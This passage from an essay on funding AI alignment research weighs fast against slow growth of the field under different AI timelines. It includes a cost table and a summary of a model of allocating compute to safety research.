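Freeman and Van Reenen's case for gradual growth assumes that findings lose little value by coming later. Many people who fund alignment reject that assumption. Zaremba argues that societies had millennia to develop safeguards for fire and decades for electricity, but will have only years for AI. On this view, research completed after very capable systems are built may come too late to help.

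In the example of a field that grows from 100 scientists to 150, the slow path provides 375 fewer scientist-years over twenty years and saves 375 units of adjustment cost. The fast path is therefore better if a scientist-year is worth more than one unit. Leaving salaries aside, suppose each unit represents half a scientist-year that colleagues lose to recruiting, training and reorganizing. They would then lose 50 scientist-years when the field adds ten people in one year, or five for every person added. Even with losses this large, the fast path provides more research over twenty years, with 2,650 scientist-years after disruption against about 2,460 for the slow path.

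A deadline changes the result. The next table counts only the work done and the costs paid before a given year.

| Years that count | Extra scientist-years on the fast path | Extra adjustment cost | Value of a scientist-year at which the paths are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 112.5 | 469 units | 4.2 units |
| 10 | 262.5 | 437.5 units | 1.7 units |
| 20 | 375 | 375 units | 1 unit |

With only five years left, a scientist-year has to be worth four times as much to justify the fast path, because people who join in the fourth or fifth year have little time to contribute and disrupt their colleagues just as much. The fast path is worse if each added person sets colleagues back five scientist-years, but clearly better if the setback is only one. Someone who expects little time can answer that the work is worth far more when it may decide whether a catastrophe happens. This may be right, but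 then the value of the research is what justifies fast hiring, since a near deadline isn't enough by itself.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) argues for early spending on safety, using a model of a company that divides its computing among customers, research on more capable systems and research on safety. In the model, safety knowledge accumulates and reduces the danger at every later stage, so early work protects for longer. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing from customers to safety early on reduces that chance to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. These percentages follow from assumptions that Gan chose, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. The model also leaves out the recruitment of scientists and considers only computing, which a company can redirect at once.

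Gan finds that a company loses little by committing to safety spending before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also makes AI more capable. The exception matters because so much alignment work has commercial value. Moving computing from capability research to safety research would also delay more powerful systems and give safety researchers more time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for using the time gained by a slower pace for safety research. Companies and governments therefore have some control over the deadline in the table.

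People who think advanced AI is decades away can answer the argument for urgency differently, by saying that the lost work can be made up. If the slow path ends twenty years from now, keeping the field at 165 scientists instead of 150 for another 25 years replaces all 375 scientist-years. They can also point out that research on today's models may not apply to much later ones, and that a field that grows fast and then shrinks loses people who don't come back. Tham and colleagues' findings on laboratories with funding gaps support the last point. The technologies Snodin and Kinniment studied took a median of 22.5 years to become self-sustaining, so donors with a long horizon have reason to plan well beyond their first round of grants.

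A funder who can't tell which view is right can quickly fund computing and short grants to established economists. This does little harm if AI develops slowly, because computing is easy to stop buying and the economists have posts to return to. The two views conflict most over doctoral places. A student who starts in 2027 would probably finish in 2032 or 2033, which is too late for people who expect the decisive work to happen within five years and early for those who expect it to take until the 2050s.
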